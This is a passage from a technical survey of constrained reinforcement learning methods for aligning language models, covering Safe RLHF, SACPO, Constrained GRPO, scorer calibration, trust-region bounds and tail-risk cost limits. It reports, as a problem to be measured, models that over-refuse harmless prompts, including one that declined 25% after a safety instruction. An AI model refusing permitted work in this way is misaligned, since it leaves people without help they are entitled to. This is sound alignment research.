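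Dai and colleagues also compared one round of Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, sacrificed one goal for the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. In theory, every achievable limit has a matching fixed penalty when training includes a KL penalty. The experiment doesn't show whether the right value was one they did not try or whether changing the penalty during training helped PPO find a better policy.

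*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF provides no proof that the final model meets its limit. Safe RLHF also handles only single prompts, not whole conversations.

### A formula for the best policy

Later methods replace much of this reinforcement learning with a formula. For a fixed λ and a given prompt x, training with a KL penalty maximises

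E[r − λc] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and E averages over the responses of π. As in the earlier two-answer example with a KL penalty, the best policy is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives

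β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the only optimum. Safe RLHF's optimum is slightly different because its KL penalty grows with λ, which in effect replaces β with β(1 + λ)/2.

The formula turns the search for the best constrained policy into a search for one number. The dual function from earlier becomes

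g(λ) = λd + E[β log Z(x)]

with the average taken over prompts. Its slope is d minus the expected cost of π_λ. If the best policy without a cost penalty already meets the limit, the right λ is zero. Otherwise, g is lowest where the expected cost equals d.

Z(x) is an average over the reference model's responses, so a designer can estimate the right λ before training a new policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) credits Huang and colleagues (2024) with a method of this kind. The estimate can be noisy when β is small, because a few responses can dominate the average. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another on r − λc counts about 22,000 times as much.

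### Helpfulness first, harmlessness second

The exponential of a sum is a product, so a designer can apply the reward and the cost one after the other. In one example with three possible answers to a prompt, a β of 0.5, and a limit of 0.1 on expected cost, the right multiplier is about 1.34.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reference model | After the reward step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
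| Risky | 1 | 1 | 40% | 62% | 10% |
| Careful | 0.7 | 0 | 40% | 34% | 80% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 10% |

The reward step multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), and the cost step multiplies it by exp(−λc/β). If the cost step comes first, the middle column becomes 4%, 64% and 32%, but the last column stays the same.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a training method called SACPO, which can use *direct preference optimization* (DPO) for both steps. DPO uses the formula in reverse, to work out the reward from the model. If a model is optimal for some reward, the difference in reward between two responses is β times the difference in their log(π/π_ref). DPO can therefore fit the model's probabilities directly to people's preferences, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

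SACPO first runs DPO on pairs ranked by helpfulness. It then runs DPO on pairs ranked by harmlessness, with the first model as the reference and β/λ in place of β. A designer can start from a published model already trained to be helpful and run only the second step.

SACPO doesn't learn the cost penalty λ. Wachi and colleagues argue that updating it during training would require repeated optimisation and depend on noisy estimates of the model's performance, so they trained models with a range of values instead. They also tried P-SACPO, a version that needs less computation. It trains one model without a cost penalty and another with a penalty that is deliberately too high, then averages their weights. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities equally and rescaling would give exactly the best policy for half the high penalty. Averaging weights only approximates this, but it worked well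 in their experiments.

The SACPO experiments started from the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF and used GPT-4 as the judge. They tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 attack prompts. The Safe RLHF study had used the same attack prompts for both, which can make a cautious model look more helpful than it is. SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both measures when it used DPO for the harmlessness step. The order of the steps usually made little difference, but one setting that trained for harmlessness first did noticeably worse. The proof assumes that each step reaches its exact optimum, which real training may not do.

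SACPO's guarantee covers only the final model. If that model meets the limit according to the learned cost, its true cost can exceed the limit by at most an amount that contains the factor exp(2e/β), where e combines the errors in the learned reward, the learned cost and λ. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 7 when e is 0.1 and about 22,000 when e is 0.5. Du and colleagues object that nothing in SACPO keeps λ close to its correct value, so the error from λ could be very large.

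### Searching for the multiplier with DPO

Du and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns λ between rounds of DPO:

- Train a model on pairs ranked by helpfulness.
- For the current λ, train a second model on pairs ranked by harmlessness.
- Sample responses from the second model and ask people several times whether each one is safe, to estimate the expected cost.
- Raise λ if the cost is above the limit, lower it if the cost is below, and train the second model again.

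They derive the training objective for the second model differently from Wachi and colleagues, but the original reference model cancels out of their expression, leaving the same objective as SACPO's second step. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they choose λ.

The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds. As the number of rounds grows, this random policy's expected cost approaches the limit or falls below it, provided that people give enough safety judgements and the preference data cover the relevant responses. Individual policies have no such guarantee, so if half of them were 0.2 over the limit and half were 0.2 under it, the random choice would meet the limit exactly, but a designer who kept the last model could end up 0.2 over.

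To avoid collecting new human judgements, Du and colleagues tested simpler versions of the method. One version fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another started from the model trained with λ = 2 and used Safe RLHF's published cost model to adjust λ further. That adjustment took less than an hour of extra training and clearly improved the results. Safe RLHF's final model still did better on its own test set but worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. The fixed-λ version fits on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory because it trains two models instead of three.

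Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, also alternate between updating the model and updating the multiplier. For each λ, their dual-based method trains the model to maximise the Lagrangian, whereas Safe RLHF takes only a small step before changing λ again. They say that methods taking such small steps often fail to converge. They prove that models trained with a nearly optimal λ come close to the best reward and to meeting the limits. The remaining gap depends on how well the network can represent the ideal policy, similar to the gap Paternain and colleagues found for neural networks in general. The proof does not cover models trained earlier in the search, when λ may be far too low.

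So none of these three guarantees covers every model the training run produces. The safe-exploration method of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, covers them all, but only if the starting model already meets every limit.

### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

Many developers now train language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). PPO needs a value network to judge whether a response did better than expected. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

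advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The obvious way to add a cost limit is to replace the reward r with r − λc. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that dividing by the standard deviation of this combined reward distorts the effect of λ, because λ also changes the standard deviation.

Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and costs of 1, 0, 1 and 0. At λ = 1, GRPO gives reward and cost equal weights of 0.71, with each score measured in its own standard deviations. At λ = 3, the weights are 0.32 for reward and 0.95 for cost. Tripling the multiplier raises the weight on cost by only a third and cuts the weight on reward by more than half. It would also reduce the weight on a second cost whose own multiplier had not changed.

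Constrained GRPO addresses this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them. With the same four responses, the weights on the reward and the cost would be 1 and 1 at λ = 1, and 1 and 3 at λ = 3. In practice, Girgis and colleagues also make the weights add up to 1, so raising one still lowers the others, but the standard deviation of the combined score no longer changes the weights in a second, less predictable way.

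Girgis and colleagues also make each cost 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the limit is a maximum violation rate. In a small grid world, an agent had to keep its rates of stepping on lava and running low on battery to 1% each. Training was more stable when the scores were standardised separately. The researchers report that Constrained GRPO also kept closer to its limits in a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, without losing task performance.

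Separate standardisation gives the cost signal the same spread for a prompt where one response in 16 is harmful as for a prompt where half are. The researchers acknowledge that the update therefore no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) found a more extreme case of the same problem. On harmful prompts, his reward was 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help, and the cost was p. The combined score is therefore 1 − (1 + λ)p, and dividing by its standard deviation removes the factor 1 + λ. If four responses have p values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, their advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60 whatever λ is.

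During training with ordinary GRPO, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of responses to new harmful prompts were still harmful, compared with 8.9% without a cost limit.

### When the scorer is biased

In these methods, training compares the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the scorer must rank those responses correctly. The multiplier changes in response to the average score, so that average must also match the true rate. A scorer that ranks responses well can still estimate the rate badly.

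Suppose the scorer's average exceeds the true rate by b. Han shows that if the multiplier λ settles between its minimum and maximum, the true rate is d − b, where d is the limit. With a limit of 10%, a scorer that overstates harm by 3 percentage points gives a true rate of 7%, and one that understates it by 3 gives 13%. If d − b is lower than any policy can achieve, λ rises to its maximum and stays there. If d − b is above the model's current rate, λ falls to zero and the limit has no effect.

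Han tested this on a two-billion-weight model that answers questions about images, with 10% limits on both harmful help to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. The scorer, an unmodified four-billion-weight model, estimated that 18% of responses to harmless prompts were refusals, when the labelled rate was 2%. With that 16-point overestimate, the true refusal rate would have had to be −6% to meet the limit. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, and training pushed the model away from refusing when refusals were already rare. This made the limit on harm much less effective.

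Han's "two-channel" method corrects the scores that affect the limit. A language model judge labels a few hundred training responses, and a simple increasing function adjusts the scorer's estimates to match those labels. The penalty and the multiplier update use the corrected scores. The basic reward still uses the original scores, because the correction gives some responses the same score even when one is better than another.

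The table shows the share of harmful responses to 1,037 new harmful prompts, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Scores standardised separately | Scores not standardised |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8.9% | 13.1% |
| Limit with original scores | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| Limit with corrected scores | 4.8% | 6.1% |

Correcting the scores made more difference than adding the limit. The improvement carried over to HADES, a set of attacks hidden in images and not used in training, where harmful responses fell from 28.9% without a limit to 12.8%. The refusal rate on 100 new harmless prompts rose from 1.3% to 4.0%.

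To check that the average score was responsible, Han distorted another scorer's estimates without changing their order. When he replaced each probability p with p^0.3, which makes it larger, both multipliers rose to their maximum of 10. When he used p³, which makes it smaller, the harm multiplier returned to zero and harmful responses averaged 12.2%, no better than without a limit. This is good evidence that the average score was responsible, since the order stayed the same.

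The 4.8% figure depends on which judge is used. The main judge saw only text and agreed well with a human who labelled 200 responses, but it missed about a quarter of the responses that the human called harmful. A stricter judge that could see the images put one corrected model at 12.6%, compared with 7.1% from the text judge. Correcting the scores helped according to both judges, but only the text judge put that model under 10%. The text judge also supplied the labels for the correction, but this overlap probably didn't matter much, because labels from a different model gave a similar result (6.6% instead of 6.1%).

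Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, without further training, cut harmful responses from 17.1% to 5.0%. But the model then refused 25% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4.0% after training under the corrected limits. The case for training therefore depends on having both limits.

Han's experiments also compare the limit with fixed penalties more clearly than Safe RLHF did. With the other scorer, one run with a limit of 10% led to 7.6% harmful responses, and its harm multiplier peaked at about 2 and ended at about 1.4. A fixed penalty of 2 gave a statistically indistinguishable 8.1%, but a fixed penalty of 1.42 gave 12.0%. So a fixed penalty can work as well as a limit, but in this case the designer would have learned the right penalty only by training with the limit first. The right penalty also depended on the scorer. With the four-billion-weight scorer, a penalty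 of 2 gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the corrected limit.

### A test on medical decisions

Constrained GRPO has had less success with a harder task. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a medical practice using 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners. At each step, the model can ask the patient a question, examine them, order a test, make a diagnosis, treat them or refer them to a specialist. The reward measures the quality of the diagnosis and treatment. One cost covers unsafe decisions, such as treating a patient who needed a referral, and another covers the expense of tests.

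Existing models made many referral errors before any further training. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. Kimi K2.6 failed to refer 40.3% of those patients, but wrongly referred 71.8% of the patients it should have treated. Training with Constrained GRPO gave better results than training without constraints, but the researchers judged the rate of safety failures far from clinically acceptable.

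The benchmark's safety cost may make referrals harder to learn because it counts unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones. The test set has 284 patients to treat and 201 to refer, so if both mistakes count equally, a model that never refers anyone is wrong 41% of the time, while one that always refers is wrong 59% of the time. The combined cost would then favour missed referrals, even though they are probably more dangerous. A separate limit on missed referrals would address this, but training would still have to find a policy that meets it.

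### Why these methods leave out CPO's update

SACPO ("Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization") uses DPO, and Constrained GRPO uses GRPO with a learned multiplier. Despite the similar names, neither solves CPO's linear problem or calculates CPO's two multipliers.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) presents the algorithm most similar to CPO. Like CPO, it corrects each step for the curvature of the KL divergence, but it adjusts its multiplier gradually, as other primal-dual methods do. People compare whole conversations and also judge whether individual conversations are harmless enough. The algorithm uses the harmlessness judgments to determine whether to raise the multiplier. Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best constrained policy, but their proof assumes finitely many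 states and actions and a policy that can represent any choice of probabilities.

Teams probably leave out CPO's update mainly for convenience. A team that already uses PPO or GRPO can add a limit by changing the score and adjusting one number after each batch. CPO's update takes more work and requires two value networks, while GRPO requires none.

CPO computes each multiplier from a single batch, which is another drawback when cost estimates are noisy. Safe RLHF and the two-channel method smooth the measured cost over several batches before they adjust λ. Smoothing makes these methods slower to react, but developers can discard every version of a language model except the last, so they need CPO's guarantee about every update less.

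## Does CPO's violation bound carry over to language models?

Whether CPO's violation bound carries over depends on what counts as an action. The bound's step-size term is zero if each action is a whole response to a single prompt, but infinite if each action is a token. Researchers have derived finite bounds to replace it, but for responses of thousands of tokens these usually exceed the highest possible cost. The term is also nonzero when a model holds a conversation or uses tools, because its earlier actions then affect its later inputs.

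### A whole response as one action

When a model answers a single prompt, its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. No later step matters, so γ can be 0, a value that Achiam and colleagues allow. If c(x, y) is the cost of response y to prompt x, then

J_C(π) = E[c(x, y)], with y drawn from π

J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(x, y)], with y drawn from π

The cost advantage A_C(x, y) is c(x, y) minus the old policy's average cost on the same prompt, so the second line follows from the first. The second line is also CPO's surrogate at γ = 0, so the surrogate is exact, and any policy whose surrogate cost is at most d meets the limit, however large δ is.

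This result assumes that the cost model is accurate, but an update may favour harmful responses that the cost model misses. CPO also solves only a linear approximation of its update problem, although the line search catches many of the resulting errors.

Sampling is a bigger problem. CPO's weight for each old response is now the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the weights are so uneven that a batch is only as informative as about a twelfth as many equally weighted responses. At 4,000 tokens, 22,000 responses are about as informative as one. A small enough δ would prevent this, but it would have to cap the KL divergence of the whole response, which would allow very little divergence per token.

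A developer can avoid the ratios by generating new responses with the proposed model and scoring them before accepting the update. If 1% of responses are harmful, a sample of 10,000 estimates that rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. For single responses that nobody acts on, this check seems a better safeguard than any of the bounds below.

### A token as one action

If each token is an action, the state is the text so far, which depends on the policy. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that language-model training normally uses no discounting, so γ = 1 and 1/(1 − γ) is infinite.

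Setting γ slightly below 1 doesn't help much. At γ = 0.999, a cost at the end of a 4,096-token response would count for less than 2% of its full value. With the same γ and δ = 0.01, the step-size term would still be about 141,000 times ε_C.

Qi and colleagues instead derive bounds for responses of at most T tokens. Their surrogate adds up the effect of changing each token's probability separately. The error comes from combinations of changes, because a different early token changes the text that later tokens follow. Let V(s) be the total variation distance between the old and new policies' next-token probabilities after text s, and let V_max be its largest value for any text. If the reward is never further than ξ from zero, the surrogate's error is at most

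2ξ × T(T − 1) × V_max²

and also at most

4ξ × E[sum of V(s) over the response]

The proof multiplies the change at each token by the change in everything after it. With T − t tokens left, the later change is at most (T − t) × V_max, and summing over positions gives the first bound. The later change is also at most 1, the largest possible total variation distance, which gives the second bound.

The first bound is tighter for short responses and the second for long ones. If V(s) is 0.005 in every state, the two bounds are equal at about 400 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the first is 839 and the second is 82, so neither is informative when the reward lies between 0 and 1.

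### How the error bound grows with length

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, look for bounds that grow more slowly with T. At each token, they multiply the largest possible change in expected advantage by the shift in the distribution of the preceding text. The table shows three ways to bound that shift for their example of 4,096 tokens, with a largest token-level KL divergence of 0.0001, a V_max of 0.005, and a total variation distance of 0.05 between the old and new distributions of whole responses.

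| How the proof bounds the shift | Growth with length | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Add the total variation distances of earlier tokens | T² | 839 |
| Add their KL divergences, then apply Pinsker's inequality | T^1.5 | 24.7 |
| Use the distance between whole responses | T | 4.1 |

If the designer knows only the KL divergence, the first figure rises to 1,677. Li and colleagues call this classical bound vacuous because the reward is at most 1. Their best bound is 4.1, which is 409 times smaller. They describe the resulting guarantee as non-vacuous, but the bound still exceeds the maximum reward.

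The bounds can fall below 1 for shorter responses. With the same KL divergence, the classical bound is 0.99 at 100 tokens. The bound of 4.1 would fall below 1 at about 1,000 tokens if the other values stayed the same. But a possible error of 0.99 would still be useless to a designer who wants at most one harmful response in a hundred.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy change less at early tokens, which affect more of the response, and also caps the average change up to each point. If the cap on the average is a tenth of the cap on a single token, the classical bound also falls to a tenth, which in the example would take it from 839 to about 84, but it still grows as T².

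### What PPO's clipping misses

PPO and GRPO usually limit updates by *clipping*. Once the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the objective no longer rewards moving it further from 1. Clipping is a poor substitute for a limit on total variation distance. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so clipping doesn't apply, although 19% of the probability moves to other tokens. If a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping applies, although only about 1% of the probability moves.

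Clipping also fails when the policies differ for reasons other than learning. Developers often generate responses with one program and train with another, and rounding differences between the two can change the probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network, a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different parts. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. (Li and colleagues state these two probabilities the wrong way round.) If the response scored badly, PPO doesn't clip this ratio, and the token can dominate the update.

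Qi and colleagues tested which updates cause training to collapse, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. They started with an unstable method and blocked only updates from poorly scored responses in which a token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to stabilise training. This may matter for cost limits, because a penalty on harmful responses works by lowering the probability of their tokens.

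### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues' remedy is to discard whole responses. Their *masking* rule has four steps:

- Store the next-token probabilities when the model generates each response.
- Compute the KL divergence between those probabilities and the training model's at every token.
- If the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, leave the whole response out of the update.
- Divide the total by the original number of responses, so the discarded ones count as zero.

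Dropping only the offending tokens would not restore the guarantee, because the two policies would still differ at those tokens. Discarding whole responses does not restore it either, because the guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold after every text the model could produce. If the rule discards any response, that condition has failed and the bound doesn't apply. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and see masking as a way to test the assumption and to remove the most damaging responses from the update.

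They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%. That may be a sensible warning level, but any rejection shows the assumption is false. The rule also discards long responses more often. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, about 96% of 400-token responses pass, but only 66% of 4,096-token ones. A developer using a cost limit should still count the discarded responses when estimating expected cost, since they may be more harmful than the rest.

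Li and colleagues tested masking by training Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with GRPO. PPO's clipping made training less stable. Training was stable with a threshold of 0.05 on the largest token-level divergence, and also with a threshold of 0.001 on the average. Each rule failed on its own when its threshold was doubled, but applying both looser rules together worked. These results support masking as a way to stabilise training, but they provide little evidence about the guarantee, because 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the numerical example, and the classical bound at 4,096 tokens would be about 839,000.

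The second bound from Qi and colleagues uses only an expected sum, and a bound of the same form follows from Li and colleagues' own "adaptive" bound. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that all their bounds depend on the largest token-level divergence and that limiting the average is not enough. This matters in practice because developers can measure only the average.

### From reward to cost

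Both papers bound the error in reward, but the same argument should work for cost. The proofs require only that the score has a maximum magnitude, and they don't depend on high scores being good. Achiam and colleagues already bound reward and cost with one theorem. In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) also use one formula for both in fixed-length tasks, although they tested their algorithm on simulated robots.

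Suppose each response costs 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the new policy's surrogate cost is at most d, the inference gives

J_C(π) ≤ d + 4 × E[sum of V(s) over the response]

To use this, an engineer would have to measure the old policy's expected cost, the surrogate's predicted change in cost, and the total variation distance between the old and new policies at each token in a sample of the old policy's responses. The new policy's probabilities have to be compared with the ones that actually generated those responses. Qi and colleagues found that training collapsed when they measured the change from recomputed probabilities instead. The cost also needs a known maximum, which the raw scores in Safe RLHF do not have.

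The formula would rarely give a useful bound. It would guarantee an overshoot of at most one percentage point only if the distances added up to no more than 0.0025 over the whole response.

A simpler bound is tighter here. If a cost lies between 0 and 1, its average cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of whole responses. In Li and colleagues' example this distance is 0.05, so expected cost can rise by at most 0.05, even though the bound on the surrogate's error is 4.1. The surrogate's error can be much larger than any possible change in expected cost because the surrogate adds up thousands of separate effects.

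An engineer can estimate the KL divergence of whole responses by adding up the token-level divergences in each response from the old model and averaging the totals. If the result is 0.01, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in cost to 7.1 percentage points. When harm is rare, a more precise calculation gives a tighter limit. Sorting responses into harmful and harmless cannot increase the KL divergence, so a harm rate of 1% could rise to at most about 3.1%.

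This bound does not include the surrogate, so it treats every change as a possible increase in harm. Once the policy reaches the limit, the bound would not permit any further change, even one that reduced harm.

### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, the model's answer affects what the user asks next. For an agent that runs code or calls other tools, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) defines each new observation as a random draw that depends on the history and the agent's latest action. Prompts after the first therefore depend on the policy, so the whole-response argument no longer works. *RTPO* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where later turns recorded under an old policy may not match the situations the current policy creates.

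In the earlier two-prompt example, the surrogate underestimates the new cost by 0.005 because it leaves out the extra follow-ups. If each turn is one action, Qi and colleagues' argument still applies, with the number of turns in place of T. The user's replies don't affect the ratios, because each reply has the same probability under both policies, given the same history. With two turns and a largest change of 0.1, the first bound is 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1² = 0.04. That is eight times the true error, but far below the 0.35 from CPO's theorem at γ = 0.9.

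Treating turns as actions also tightens the bound for longer tasks. Suppose an agent takes ten turns of 400 tokens, the KL divergence at each token is at most 0.0001, and the total cost of the task is at most 1. The token-level bound is about 1,600. The KL divergence of a whole turn is at most 0.04, which gives a turn-level bound of 3.6. To guarantee an overshoot of at most 0.01, the total variation distance of each turn would have to stay below about 0.007.

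Some training methods already work with turns. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each turn as one action when it estimates advantages, and *AT²PO* (2026) computes and clips one ratio per turn. Neither limits cost, but *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) models customer-service dialogue as a CMDP with a limit on total cost.

Changes in policy are harder to measure for agents than for models that give single responses. *Turn-PPO* notes that interaction with an environment makes samples more variable. According to *RTPO*, developers often shorten or summarise the history while the agent is running but train on the full history, which biases the ratios. Testing each proposed policy before accepting it is also less reliable for agents, because the test depends on simulated users and tools reacting as real ones would.

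## What harm can an average cost limit let through?

Suppose an assistant answers a hundred prompts under a limit of 0 on average cost. Ninety answers have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 8. The average is −0.1, so the assistant meets the limit even though ten of its answers are badly harmful. On Safe RLHF's scale, a cost of 8 means an annotator would almost certainly call the answer unsafe.

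The harmless answers have negative costs, so they offset the harmful ones. Extra caution on harmless prompts makes this worse by lowering those costs further. If the cost of a harmless answer fell from −1 to −2, the limit would allow 20 harmful answers in a hundred instead of 11.

Requiring every cost to be zero or more prevents this. If each safe answer cost 0, the average would be 0.8, and only an assistant with no harmful answers could meet a limit of 0. With a positive limit d, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction d/t of answers can cost t or more. At a limit of 0.1, at most 1.25% of answers can cost 8 or more. But answers can still be more harmful if they are rarer, since the same limit allows one answer in a thousand to cost 100.

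### Penalising each unsafe response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, sets negative costs to zero before averaging. For a response with reward r and cost c, it maximises the expected value of

r − λ × max(0, c)

minus the usual KL penalty. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average of max(0, c), up to a cap, and it never falls. In the opening example that average is 0.8, so λ would keep rising even though the plain average meets the limit. In practice, the algorithm trains on reward alone for the safe responses in a batch, and on a weighted mix of reward and cost for the unsafe ones.

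RePO still constrains an average, but of max(0, c) rather than c. Limiting that average to zero is the same as requiring every response to be safe. Peng and colleagues prove this equivalence for a λ that can grow without bound. If λ is capped, the trained model can still give a harmful response that earns enough reward.

RePO was tested on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, using Safe RLHF's prompts, reward model and cost model. The table's last column shows GPT-4's verdicts, mostly on other prompts.

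| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
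| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show safe responses compensating for unsafe ones in real models. On Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was well below zero, yet 23% of responses were unsafe. In a more direct test, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost already met the limit but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

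RePO's higher safety did not reduce the average reward in either model. However, the Safe RLHF and SACPO versions of Alpaca-7B appear to be models that other teams had already published, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. GPT-4 still classified more than a quarter of RePO's responses as unsafe.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Another approach is to limit the upper end, or tail, of the cost distribution. Kim and Oh (2022) motivate this in *TRC* by comparing two policies whose costs follow bell curves with the same average but different spreads. If the average is 10 and failure means a cost above 20, a limit on the average treats both policies the same, even though one with a standard deviation of 2 almost never fails and one with a standard deviation of 10 fails 16% of the time.

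Researchers use several tail conditions:

- A *value-at-risk* (VaR) limit caps the probability that cost exceeds d, for example at 10%.
- A *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) limit requires the average of the worst 10% of costs to be at most d.
- A *Cantelli* limit uses only the mean and variance of the cost. If p is the permitted probability of exceeding d, it requires the mean to be at most d and (1/p − 1) × variance ≤ (d − mean)².

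The Cantelli limit comes from an inequality that bounds the chance of a cost far above the mean, whatever the distribution. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that any policy that meets the Cantelli limit also meets the CVaR limit, and that any that meets the CVaR limit also meets the VaR limit.

The table applies each condition to the opening example, with d = 0 and a tail of 10%. A harmful answer has a cost of 8 and a reward of 1, and a safe answer has a cost of −1 and a reward of 0.4.

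| Limit | Largest share of harmful answers | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 11.1% | 0.467 |
| VaR | 10% | 0.460 |
| CVaR | 1.1% | 0.407 |
| Cantelli | 0.13% | 0.401 |

The VaR limit barely helps here, and it ignores severity. If each harmful answer had a cost of 800 instead of 8, the limit would still allow one answer in ten to be harmful. The Cantelli limit is far stricter than needed to keep harmful answers to at most 10%, so it gives up reward unnecessarily.

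That loss is accepted because tails are hard to estimate. With 1,000 trajectories, only ten determine the average of the worst 1%, while all 1,000 contribute to the mean and variance. Kim and Oh also use the mean and variance, but they assume that costs follow a bell curve, which can badly underestimate rare harms. If one answer in ninety costs 8 and the rest cost −1, the bell-curve formula gives about 1.6 for the average of the worst 1%, but the true average is 8.

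Both methods adapt CPO's update. To do this, "Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization" has to write the square of a trajectory's total cost as a sum over steps. It adds the cost so far, y, to the state. Without discounting, a step with cost c then gets the value c² + 2yc. In a conversation with three harmful answers that each cost 1, the values are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 3². The third harmful answer therefore counts five times as much as the first, which discourages the policy from concentrating harm in a few conversations.

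The method also has two kinds of recovery step. If no allowed step can bring the predicted mean within the limit, the update lowers the mean. If the mean can meet the limit but the Cantelli condition can't be satisfied, the update reduces the violation of that condition. The method's worst-case bound can be very loose, for the same reason as CPO's.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that, of the methods tested, only its own reliably met the VaR limit during training on all three control benchmarks. Kim and Oh report that their method met its CVaR limits in every experiment, including one with a real wheeled robot, and performed 1.93 times as well as the baselines. None of these experiments involved a language model.

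### High confidence about the average

Sampling error creates a different problem, because a policy can appear to meet an average limit when it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* proposes HC-RLHF, which trains under the condition

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ d

where K shrinks as the samples grow. The algorithm then measures the model's average cost on prompts it held back from training, and adds a margin for sampling error based on Student's t-test. If the result is above d, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. At 90% confidence, it returns a model that breaks the limit at most 10% of the time.

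This makes an average limit more reliable, but the limit still doesn't cover the tail. The assistant in the opening example would pass a test on 4,000 responses about 86% of the time, and it should pass, because its average cost is below 0.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects candidates that break the limit. In a separate experiment with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met them all, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Meeting the limits did not visibly reduce reward: GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's responses for helpfulness on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. A stricter limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so this gain probably reflects differences in training or in how GPT-4 judges responses.

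These limits are also hard to interpret. The researchers trained the cost model only on comparisons between responses, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point, so an average cost below 0 is little evidence of how many responses are safe.

### Comparing whole distributions

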